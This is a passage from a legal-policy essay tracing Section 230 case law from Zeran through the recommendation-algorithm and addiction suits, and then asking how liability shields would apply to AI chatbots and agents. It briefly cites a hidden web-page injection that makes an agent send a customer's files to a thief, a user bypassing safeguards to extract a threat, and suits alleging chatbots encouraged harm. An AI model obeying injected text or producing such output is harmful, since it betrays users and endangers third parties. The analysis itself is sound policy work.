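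The most influential sentence in Wilkinson's *Zeran* opinion said that Section 230 bars suits over "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", and gave as examples the choices to run a post, take it down, delay it or change it. This went further than the case required, because Zeran had not accused AOL of altering anything. Later judges still used the whole list, and Rozenshtein found that virtually every court to address Section 230 has followed *Zeran*'s general approach.

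### From message boards to marketplaces and design

The defendants in *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998) were AOL and the gossip columnist Matt Drudge, whom AOL paid $3,000 a month. AOL had announced the deal in a press release and kept the right to remove his material. In August 1997 Drudge falsely reported that Sidney Blumenthal, who was about to start work at the White House, had a history of spousal abuse. Drudge retracted the story, but Blumenthal and his wife sued. Judge Paul Friedman wrote that on "a clean slate" he would have agreed with the couple about AOL's liability. He dismissed AOL anyway, because Drudge was "another" content provider and nobody claimed that AOL had helped write the story. He concluded that the protection Congress had offered to encourage moderation applied even to a service that had not attempted any.

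Courts then extended the shield to online commerce. In *Gentry v. eBay* (2002), a California appeals court dismissed claims by people who had bought sports memorabilia with forged autographs. The buyers had sued over eBay's failure to provide certificates of authenticity and over its seller ratings, but the court reasoned that the false descriptions came from the sellers and the ratings from other users. Cox rejects the common criticism that Section 230 was never meant for online commerce. CompuServe had an "electronic mall" and Prodigy sold goods by mail order before 1996, and he says that he and Wyden had such businesses in mind. Whether or not he remembers correctly, the term "interactive computer service" does not exclude them.

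Design is harder to fit within "publisher". In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), the family of a girl who had lied about her age to join the site sued after a man she met through it sexually assaulted her, arguing that MySpace should have verified ages. The Fifth Circuit held that this was a complaint about publishing, since the harm came from messages the two had exchanged. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar view in a 2019 case against Armslist, a site for gun sales. A man under a court order not to possess firearms had bought a pistol through the site and killed his wife and two other women. The suit concerned features that allegedly made it easy to avoid background checks, including a filter for private sellers.

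In 2016 the First Circuit protected Backpage.com in the same way from a suit by victims of sex trafficking, who alleged that the site accepted anonymous payments, did not verify email addresses and stripped identifying data from photographs, which made the crimes harder to trace. Cox calls the ruling an outlier, partly because the plaintiffs had given up the argument that Backpage helped to write the advertisements. When new plaintiffs alleged that it had changed the wording, a trial judge in the same circuit let the allegation defeat the shield. By then Congress was amending the statute in response to anger over the first ruling.

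Careful readers disagree about whether design is part of publishing. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Writes in Favor of a Narrow Reading* that deciding how to organize a newspaper and which features to include is a publisher's job, so the same choices on a website should count as publishing. His argument is fair for choices about layout, but it does not explain why accepting anonymous payments is publishing, since a newspaper's billing is separate from its editorial work.

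### The first limits: shared authorship and promises

The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) set the first major limit. The site, which matched people seeking housemates, required them to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Two housing groups sued under housing discrimination laws. The judges ruled 8 to 3 that the site could face trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drawing a line on Web bias*, which quotes them as saying the shield "was not meant to create a lawless, no-man's land on the Internet."

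The ruling depended on the definition of a content provider. The Digital Media Law Project's *Roommates.com* explains that the site lost protection for user profiles because it required people to supply the information as a condition of using the service and offered only a fixed set of answers. It also lost protection for its search and email functions because it had built them to sort people by those answers. It kept protection for an open comment box, where users could write whatever they liked. The judges held that a site develops content when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a libel does not meet that test, but removing the word "not" from a harmless sentence so that it becomes libelous does.

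The site lost the shield but still won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate. Section 230 often ends a lawsuit before a court decides whether the defendant broke a law.

The Ninth Circuit found a different limit in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began turning up at her office. She repeatedly sent Yahoo the signed statement and identification its policy required, but heard nothing. The day before a local news program was due to cover the story, Yahoo's director of communications called and said she would personally walk the papers over to the department responsible. About two more months passed before Barnes sued.

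The judges rejected her claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service it had undertaken, because the service was removing content, which is what publishers do. They let her claim that Yahoo had broken a promise go ahead, because that duty came from the promise and not from Yahoo's position as a publisher. They also observed that the word "immunity", which Wilkinson had used, does not appear in (c)(1), and they told courts to look at the source of the duty instead of the label on the claim. This gives companies an awkward incentive to ignore victims, because an employee who tells a victim that she will fix the problem creates a legal risk that ignoring the victim would avoid.

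### What the 1996 record can prove

To show that *Zeran* departed from Congress's intent, a critic needs evidence that lawmakers meant to keep liability for a service that knew about a particular post. The most prominent attempt is Justice Clarence Thomas's (2020) statement in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Group USA, LLC*, a dispute between two makers of security software. Thomas agreed that the Supreme Court should not hear the case but urged it to review the broad reading of Section 230 in a suitable one. Eric Goldman, a law professor who defends the statute, objected in a blog post, *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, that Thomas had moved casually between (c)(1) and the rest of the section in a case about filtering tools. The objection is fair, but it does not answer Thomas's textual arguments.

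One argument is that if Congress had wanted to end all liability for users' posts, it could have written in (c)(1), as it did in (c)(2), that no provider "shall be held liable". The difference in wording probably means something, but *Barnes* suggests an explanation unrelated to distributors, which is that a company can be liable for breaking a promise about a post without being treated as its publisher. Thomas also finds it odd that Congress would abolish knowledge-based liability in Section 230 when the same 1996 law made it a crime to "knowingly" display obscene material to children. Yet Section 230 expressly leaves enforcement of that crime alone, an exception Congress would have wanted if it thought the shield was broad.

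His last argument is the best. Ain's opinion, which Congress was trying to overrule, had treated "publisher" and "distributor" as separate categories, so lawmakers who wrote only "publisher" may well have meant only that category. Rozenshtein relies on the same point and thinks it can outweigh the treatise definition that Wilkinson used. Wilkinson, however, read Ain and Leisure as describing two standards of fault within one large class of publishers. Neither Ain nor Leisure had to decide whether a service is liable when it ignores a victim's complaint, because CompuServe was not shown to have known about the statements and Prodigy lost whether it knew or not.

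The legislative debate does not settle the matter either. In *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*, Jeff Kosseff (2023) found that Congress held no hearing on the statute and that the House debate fills less than four pages. The House approved the text by 420 votes to 4. Representative Zoe Lofgren compared holding services liable to blaming a mailman for what is inside "a plain brown envelope". The mailman in her comparison does not know what is in the envelope, and she did not discuss one who has been told.

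A committee of both chambers then changed "an information content provider" in the bill to "another information content provider", dropped a ban on internet regulation by the Federal Communications Commission, and added a sentence barring state-law claims that were "inconsistent with this section." Kosseff reads these edits as a shift from stopping regulators to stopping lawsuits. The committee gave its explanation in three paragraphs of a 214-page report, where it mentioned overruling Ain but did not mention complaints.

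Rozenshtein adds that Section 230 became law as part of the Communications Decency Act, most of which punished indecent speech online. He doubts that lawmakers who accepted the chilling effect of criminal penalties would have been alarmed by the chilling effect of libel suits. Cox replies that his bill was written as an alternative to those penalties, and that negotiators put both in the final law so that senators who had voted for the penalties would not have to reverse themselves. If so, the combined law is a compromise between two camps, and no single purpose can be inferred from it.

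Evidence from after 1996 favors the broad reading but carries less weight. In 2002, a House committee wrote that courts had interpreted Section 230 correctly, and cited *Zeran*. Cox and Wyden, who sponsored the section, have both said that Judge Wilkinson decided *Zeran* correctly. But a committee writing six years later cannot establish what the 1996 Congress meant, and the sponsors' statements came even later.

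Even Cox's support has a limit that is hard to square with *Zeran*. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court refused to let a lawyer enforce a removal order against Yelp. Cox thinks Congress did not intend to let a platform "thumb its nose" in this way at a court that has found a post defamatory, and he says he would adjust the wording to prevent this result if he could go back to 1996. But a court's judgment is the most reliable notice a platform can get, and if notice makes no difference, as Wilkinson held, it is not obvious why a judgment should.

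The claim of departure is unproven on the question *Zeran* decided, because the text allows both readings and nobody in 1996 left a clear answer on the record. Rozenshtein thinks the weight of the evidence is against Wilkinson, but he concludes more firmly that the statute is ambiguous and that courts were wrong to treat the broad reading as the only one.

The case is stronger against some later rulings. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the operator of a website about stolen art received an email accusing a lawyer of owning looted paintings, changed some of its wording and posted it with a note of his own. The Ninth Circuit held that selecting the email and making minor edits did not make him a developer of its content. That is difficult to reconcile with "in whole or in part", and Cox and Thomas both object to this kind of reading. Cox believes that *Roommates.com* largely corrected the mistake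 and that, apart from a few notorious cases, courts "have gotten it right." Thomas remained critical in July 2024, when the Court declined to hear a suit over Snapchat's design. In *Doe v. Snap, Inc*, Thomas (2024), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that platforms were using Section 230 as a "get-out-of-jail free card."

### Borrowing a word for a developer shield

Congress could have avoided most of this dispute with a few more words. If the statute had said "publisher or distributor, with or without notice," it would have explicitly protected AOL. If it had preserved liability for services that ignore specific complaints, Zeran would have had his trial. Either wording would have forced members to take a position on liability after notice, which they could avoid by writing "publisher."

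The word "publisher" was a poor guide because it covered several duties. A publisher may have to check material in advance, respond to complaints, obey a judgment and answer for its own edits. Congress had clearly thought about the first duty, but judges had to work out the others case by case.

The same thing could happen with "manufacturer", a natural word to borrow for AI. Suppose a bill provided that no frontier developer "shall be treated as the manufacturer" of an application that a customer builds on its model. Product liability law requires manufacturers to design products safely and warn of dangers, including, in many states, those they discover after the sale. It also holds retailers responsible for defective goods. A judge following Wilkinson's reasoning could conclude that, because everyone in the chain of sale answers for the defect, protection from the manufacturer's liability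 also covers the lesser kinds. Under Thomas's reasoning, a judge could conclude that the bill mentions only manufacturers and let the victim sue the developer as a supplier that failed to warn.

Ball's proposal to protect certified developers from suits over customers' misuse raises the same problem as Zeran. A fraud victim might write to a developer, identify the account the criminal is using and get no reply. If the statute mentioned only "misuse", a judge would have to decide whether the developer's inaction was part of the customer's misuse or a separate wrong.

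Wilkinson's worry about the burden of complaints would apply here too, since a popular model has many users and some complaints would be false or malicious. But a developer that keeps records of an account's activity can check what the customer asked the model to do, whereas AOL could not easily tell whether a statement about a stranger was true. The case for protecting a developer that has received a specific warning is therefore weaker than the case for protecting AOL was, and a drafter who wants that protection anyway should have to write it into the clause.

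## Writing for products that do not exist yet: recommendation algorithms, app design and AI output

Congress passed Section 230 with message boards in mind, where one person posted and others read. Within fifteen years the big online services were ranking posts for each reader, rewarding people for coming back, and supplying filters and buttons that shaped what users posted. Courts had already read "publisher" to cover many of these choices, so plaintiffs began suing over the product instead of the post, under the product liability law that applies to cars and power tools. Judges still disagree about whether a given feature counts as a product or as publishing, and this matters for AI because an AI product composes the text itself.

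### Lemmon v. Snap: a duty to design a safe product

On May 28, 2017, three young men died when their car left a Wisconsin road at about 113 miles an hour and hit a tree. Minutes earlier, a passenger had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which superimposed the user's speed on a photo or video. The app also gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents of two of the men sued Snap for negligent design. They alleged that the company knew or should have known about this belief from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit.

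The trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). The panel applied the three-part test from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, under which Section 230 protects a defendant only if it provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue comes from someone else. Snap met only the first part. Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that a manufacturer has a duty not to design an unreasonably dangerous product, while a publisher reviews and edits material and decides whether to publish it. Snap could have made its app safer without altering anything its users posted. Snap had also created the filter and the rewards itself, so the information at issue did not come from someone else.

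Snap objected that the filter mattered only because users could send the results to friends. Wardlaw answered that publishing is "a but-for cause of just about everything" an internet publishing business does, so a causal link to publishing is not enough for protection. She added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the boys their friends' speeding pictures, because that claim would treat Snap as the publisher of other people's posts. The judges did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

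*Lemmon* was an easy case for the product theory because the danger did not depend on anyone reading anything. Recommendation algorithms are harder because a defect in one usually consists of showing a person one post instead of another, and choosing among posts is what publishers do.

### Gonzalez and Taamneh: the Supreme Court avoids the question

Nohemi Gonzalez, an American, died in a 2015 ISIS attack on a Paris bistro. Her family sued Google, alleging that YouTube had helped ISIS recruit by hosting its videos and recommending them to users. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected recommendations, at least where the algorithm treated all content similarly. Howe's *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* reports that the majority conceded that the statute "shelters more activity than Congress envisioned it would". The Supreme Court took the case together with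 a suit against Twitter, Facebook and Google by relatives of Nawras Alassaf, whom an ISIS gunman had killed along with 38 others at an Istanbul nightclub.

The Supreme Court decided the Istanbul case, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), first, and did so without applying Section 230. The family relied on a federal law that allows suits against anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". All nine justices ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the wrong had to be the nightclub attack itself, not the general activities of ISIS. The companies had treated ISIS like their more than a billion other users, and their algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", so Thomas saw at most a passive failure to act.

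At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Elena Kagan remarked that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet." The Court disposed of the case in three unsigned pages on the same day as the Istanbul ruling. It said most or all of the family's complaint seemed to fail under that ruling or under lower-court holdings the family had not challenged, and it sent the case back without deciding what Section 230 covers.

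A Harvard Law Review comment, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), accuses the Court of avoiding its duty. Lower courts had considered Section 230 first, to spare platforms the expense of litigating the other issues, and now had to decide when they could skip it. The criticism has some force, but it omits a point that is useful to anyone considering a shield. The justices thought Google would probably win without one, because the ordinary requirements for aiding and abetting were hard to meet.

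Thomas's description of the algorithms was also narrower than it sounds, because he accepted the parties' account, in which the software matched any content with any user likely to view it. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, noted that social media companies could point to the passage in other litigation, including the addiction suits then pending in California. Those suits gave lawyers a reason to collect evidence about how particular features had been designed, and the justices had seen no such evidence.

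### Anderson and Doe v. Meta: two courts on recommendations

In the Third Circuit's *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, who had copied a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had put the video on Nylah's For You Page, a feed it assembles for each user from age, behavior and other data. She had not searched for the video. The complaint alleged that the company already knew other children had died the same way.

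Judge Patty Shwartz revived the suit with an argument from free speech law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation, the Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. Shwartz reasoned that if a curated feed is TikTok's speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only from liability for information "provided by another". TikTok's concession that its algorithm was indistinguishable from the ones in *Moody* supported her reasoning.

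All three judges agreed that the trial court was wrong to dismiss the whole case, but only two adopted this reasoning. Judge Paul Matey would have revived the case on narrower ground. He read Section 230 as protecting TikTok for hosting the videos but not for distributing and recommending ones it knew to be harmful, a view close to Thomas's argument about distributors.

Matey's reasoning is easier to defend than the majority's. A newspaper that picks which readers' letters to print expresses something by its choice, but the readers still wrote the letters. If expressive selection were enough to make content the platform's own, a forum that removed racist posts and kept the rest might lose protection for everything it kept, which is nearly the result in the Prodigy case that Congress set out to reverse. Goldman objects to the decision in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*.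 The Electronic Privacy Information Center favors holding platforms accountable, and its *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* approves of the result but not the reasoning.

The majority limited its holding. Shwartz wrote that if Nylah had found the video through TikTok's search box, TikTok might have looked more like a storehouse of other people's content than a promoter of it. She also acknowledged a possible conflict with an earlier Third Circuit ruling on AOL and cited decisions from seven other circuits that might point the other way.

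The best recent example of the opposite approach is the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Two women from the Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion on behalf of people displaced by attacks on their villages. They alleged that Facebook was defectively designed because it rewarded inflammatory posts with likes and comments, its algorithm amplified those posts, and it gave people no way to report them in Burmese.

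All three judges voted on April 28, 2026 to dismiss. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion distinguished *Lemmon* because the speed filter had endangered the boys without other people's posts, whereas here the posts were the harm. Circuit precedent already treated matching users with content as publishing. The likes came from users, and nobody alleged that the algorithm singled out anti-Rohingya material. The claim about reporting tools might have fared better, since the same court had let such a claim against Twitter go forward in 2025, but the Rohingya women's lawyers barely argued it and so forfeited it.

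The same three judges then wrote separately that their court's precedents were wrong. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, said that the court had read "publisher" much too broadly. One of her examples was a 2025 ruling that protected the dating app Grindr from a claim that it had matched a minor with adult men who abused him. She would protect decisions to publish, withdraw or alter content, but not recommendations, and she agreed with the reasoning in *Anderson*. Nelson thought the court had departed from Section 230's original public meaning and made it "an all-purpose liability shield for internet platforms". He wanted to restore the common-law line between publishers and distributors. According to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, he would still protect some algorithms that Berzon would not.

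Even the opinion of the court says "We have expanded Section 230", in a footnote rejecting the distributor argument. This is good evidence that judges widened the shield beyond the ordinary meaning of its words, but weaker evidence of what Congress intended in 1996, since none of the three pointed to anything in the record about ranking posts or matching strangers. The plaintiffs have asked the full court to rehear the case. Meta told the court in June that the precedents did not need revisiting (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?*, published by Part of the Appeal, a newsletter that tracks the court, lists Fletcher, Nelson and Ronald Gould among the judges likely to favor a narrower reading.

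Critics of *Anderson* and Berzon argue that removing protection for recommendations would achieve little. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), Mike Masnick contends that the First Amendment protects recommendations anyway because they are opinions. He expects plaintiffs to lose, but only after expensive litigation that small sites, unlike large companies, cannot afford. He is right about the cost. His prediction that plaintiffs would lose was first tested a month later, in suits that were mostly about features other than recommendations.

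### The addiction trials

Thousands of plaintiffs accuse social media companies of designing their apps to hook children. Their complaints follow *Lemmon* closely and concern how the apps work, including the rewards and notifications that bring users back. Colorado's solicitor general, Shannon Stevenson, told the Ninth Circuit that the companies could fix these features "without looking at any third party content at all." That is a workable test, but a complaint that a platform recommended dieting videos to a teenager would fail it, because the platform cannot stop recommending them without looking at the videos.

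In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury split the award 70-30 between the companies, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). The same month a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million in damages against Meta for misleading users about safety and enabling the sexual exploitation of children. In August the judge there ordered Meta to put another $567 million into a youth mental health fund.

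Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). This is the company's best argument, because people would not scroll for hours without content to look at. But it resembles Snap's losing argument in 2021, when Wardlaw declined to treat a causal link to users' posts as enough for immunity. Meta would need to show that the jury blamed the choice of posts, and a general verdict may not reveal that. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had already rejected a similar defense on April 10. It allowed the state's suit over Instagram to continue because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from the information on it (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*,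 2026).

The federal litigation is larger, with about 2,400 suits before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. About 3,300 more are in California's state courts. On July 1, Gonzalez Rogers cleared the states to try their claims against Meta, finding real factual disputes over whether its products addict minors and whether it deliberately targeted them. In August the Ninth Circuit declined to hear the companies' Section 230 appeal before trial, and The Next Web reported that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey would open their case on August 18. Meta told the court that the four states wanted $1.4 trillion in penalties, close to the company's market value. It also disputes that social media addiction is a recognized diagnosis.

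Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada state court decision that let the attorney general proceed with claims that Meta designed its services to addict young people. According to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026), the company argues that both the First Amendment and Section 230 bar the suit. If the Court took the case, it could settle whether "publisher" covers the design of an app. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have already said that the Court should address Section 230's scope.

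### The Buffalo shooting: losing on causation

In May 2022 a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued the companies behind the platforms he had used. They argued, according to the New York Appellate Division's *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), that badges, streaks, trophies and emojis had addicted him to the platforms, and that the addiction ultimately caused him to commit mass murder. That intermediate court dismissed the suits 3 to 2, relying on both Section 230 and the First Amendment (Goldman, *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*).

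The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, then had five questions before it, including whether a social media platform is a product and whether Section 230 displaces product liability claims. On November 23, 2026, it ruled 4 to 3 for the companies and answered very few of the questions. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, counts the vote as 3-1-3 because Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote for the companies but gave her own reasons.

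The unsigned, six-paragraph majority opinion left in place the Section 230 dismissal of the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints never said what was addictive about those services. It dismissed the claims against Meta, Google, Reddit and their subsidiaries because, in the majority's view, the shooter's crime was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation between the design of the platforms and the deaths. A footnote limited the ruling to cases in which the addictive features harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. The three dissenters would have let the case go forward. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that they cited the gunman's diary, where he called himself an online "addict".

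Halligan agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products." So four of the seven judges accepted the design theory at this stage, although the families lost. She disagreed with the dissenters about causation. The gunman had planned the attack carefully, and she knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime. The families themselves also acknowledged that racist posts were a necessary link in the causal chain. She added that New York's endorsement of the "traditional editorial functions" test, from *Zeran*, does little to answer whether modern platforms' conduct counts as such a function.

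As in *Taamneh*, the companies escaped a suit over a mass killing because the plaintiffs could not connect the product closely enough to the crime. A frontier developer could make the same argument when a customer commits a crime with its model. OpenAI is already doing so in asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it had no way to know about the plan and no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

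### Is a chatbot's answer "information provided by another"?

Section 230 would protect an AI developer only if the harmful text came from "another information content provider". Anyone partly responsible for a text counts as its provider, so the same text can have two providers. If a user's prompt and the developer's model together produce a libel, the developer can be one of its providers, in which case Section 230 does not protect it.

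Section 230's sponsors, Cox and Wyden, both said in 2023 that it does not protect what generative AI writes. Cox said that to be protected, a company must not have contributed to creating the content, so when someone challenges what ChatGPT writes, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Wyden said the law is about hosting and organizing users' speech, not a company's own products. Statements made 27 years after the vote prove little by themselves, but the statute's definition of a provider supports them.

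Justice Gorsuch made a similar point during the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023. He said that AI writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting other people's content, and that such output is not protected. He then asked the lawyers to assume this was right so that he could ask about recommendations. The remark shows how one justice was thinking, but it has no legal force.

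The argument for protecting chatbot output begins with search engines. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit protected Google when an automated snippet joined a man's name to part of an unrelated entry about a crime against a child, because Google had not contributed materially to what made the text objectionable. A chatbot does something similar when it quotes or summarizes a web page, and the user chooses the subject and often the wording. Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued for protecting ChatGPT on similar grounds in 2023. She has since changed her view. She told Brown that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that express their developers' editorial framing, which makes the developers at least partial creators.

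One could also treat the chatbot itself as the other provider, since the developer cannot predict every answer. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". A person libeled on Facebook can at least try to find and sue the author, but a chatbot has no assets and nobody can sue it.

The answer probably depends on the kind of output. If a user asks a model to summarize a libelous article, the libel came from another person, and a court could reasonably protect the developer. If the model invents a criminal accusation, that reason for protection is missing. The hard cases fall in between, such as when a user spends an hour getting around a model's safeguards to extract a threatening letter. By writing the threat, the model has surely made the kind of material contribution that cost Roommates.com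 its protection. But Miers thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately defeated them. Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. Miers expects that legislators will eventually need to write a new immunity for generative AI.

Courts have decided little about how Section 230 applies to AI output. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, no defendant had seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text as of April 2026. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law by arguing that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as a statement of fact.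 Tran thinks AI companies are avoiding a ruling that could make them lose both their Section 230 and First Amendment defenses. That may be so, but OpenAI's lawyers would have used the defamation argument anyway, because it was simpler and enough to win.

The main ruling against a chatbot company avoided Section 230 in the same way as *Lemmon*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot sued over its design. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Tran overstates the ruling by describing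 it as cleanly resolving the question as a design defect. The judge ruled before hearing any evidence, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Some legislators do not want to wait for the courts. In 2023 Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230. Brown opposes this because liability is not always clear-cut and smaller companies might withdraw useful tools. Victims would still have to prove their claims, however, so the exclusion would not by itself make anyone liable. It would mainly affect cases like the summarized article, where the developer did little more than a search engine does.

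### The White House's "third parties" language

The White House's legislative recommendations of March 20, 2026 would avoid the Section 230 question by creating a separate rule. They include a recommendation that states not hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Congress has not enacted this, but the phrase could easily end up in a bill because it is short and sounds fair. It sounds fair because it appears to restate an existing principle, that a company selling a lawful product is not liable for every crime a buyer commits with it.

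Tran identifies the main difficulty, which is that the recommendations do not define where a failure of design ends and a third party's conduct begins. The drafters evidently accept that developers have duties about design, since the recommendations call for age checks on AI platforms that minors are likely to use and preserve state laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis, and Tran expects a specific rule like that to survive. A rule requiring developers to monitor how customers behave and adapt their safeguards would be easier to attack as a penalty for what customers do. States might therefore write only narrow rules, even if courts would have upheld broader ones.

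The boundary is harder to find for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent acts as well as writes. Several ordinary features of agents would leave a judge unsure how to apply the White House's wording.

| Feature of the agent | Example | What the phrase leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing its own methods | A customer asks for a list of sales leads, and the agent copies a private database to get them | Whether a legal request can be an "unlawful use" when nobody intended a crime |
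| Taking in text from strangers | A thief hides instructions in a web page, and the agent obeys them and sends the thief a customer's files | Whether someone with no account has "used" the model |
| Default permissions | The agent can transfer money without asking, and an intruder who steals a password empties an account | Whether the suit is about the theft or the default setting |
| Memory | A model adapts to one user over months and ends up helping to plan an assault | How much of the conduct is the user's |
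| Delegation | One company's agent hires another company's agent, which commits fraud | Whether software, or only the person behind it, can be a "third party" |

Judges who followed *Lemmon* would ask which duty the developer had broken. They would let a suit over the default setting go ahead, because the developer could have required a confirmation without policing anyone's behavior. Judges who followed *Doe v. Meta* would ask whether the harm depended on the third party, and would dismiss the same suit because there would have been no loss without the thief. Both approaches come from the same court and use the same test, so a drafter can't count on the phrase "third parties" to produce either result.

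The clause is also least needed where it seems most justified, when a customer's crime was unforeseeable. The developer would probably win such a case without a shield, as the companies did in *Taamneh* and the Buffalo case, though the clause would still save it some litigation costs and give it the same rule in every state. The clause would change the outcome mainly where the crime was foreseeable, for example because the developer knew that criminals were using a particular feature and did nothing about it.

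Congress could exclude from the protection claims that the developer was careless in its own design, safeguards or default permissions. Victims in most of the table's examples could then sue. But the remaining protection would bar little beyond claims that hold a developer liable for a customer's crime without any fault of its own, which negligence law does not allow anyway. If Congress wants to protect developers further, it would have to name the careless design decisions for which they should not be liable.

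## Setting the conditions a developer must meet to keep its protection

A legislature that protects careless developers from some lawsuits can demand something in return. Congress did this in 1998, when it protected internet companies from copyright suits on condition that they help copyright owners fight piracy. Courts spent the next quarter century deciding how much help the conditions required. In March 2026, the Supreme Court held that an internet access provider was not liable even though it had broken the conditions, which left other access providers with little reason to meet them.

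### The copyright bargain of 1998

Someone who copies a song without permission infringes the copyright directly. Before 2026, courts also held two groups liable for infringement by others. Contributory infringers knew about the infringement and encouraged it or materially contributed to it. Vicarious infringers could have stopped it and profited directly from it, like the owner of a dance hall where the band plays unlicensed music. Damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement is willful, so a website with millions of users could owe a ruinous sum for their uploads. Section 230 does not protect the website, because it does not affect intellectual property law.

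The Digital Millennium Copyright Act addressed this risk with a safe harbor, now Section 512 of the copyright statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes it as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. It covers services that carry internet traffic, keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, host what users post, or link to other sites. A service that qualifies owes no damages for its users' infringement, but a judge can still order it to take limited steps, such as closing an account.

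Every service must adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances". Hosts such as YouTube must also register an agent to receive complaints and remove material "expeditiously" when a copyright owner sends a proper notice. The user who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores it unless the owner sues. A host must remove material even without a notice if it actually knows that the material infringes, or if it is aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent", which lawyers call red flag knowledge. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control". Access providers have no takedown duty, because there is nothing on their systems to take down.

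Congress also limited these conditions. As Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, under Section 512(m) services do not have to monitor their users or look for infringement to keep their protection. Under Section 512(l), a service outside the safe harbor can still argue that it did nothing wrong, and a court may not hold the missed conditions against it.

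### What a host has to know

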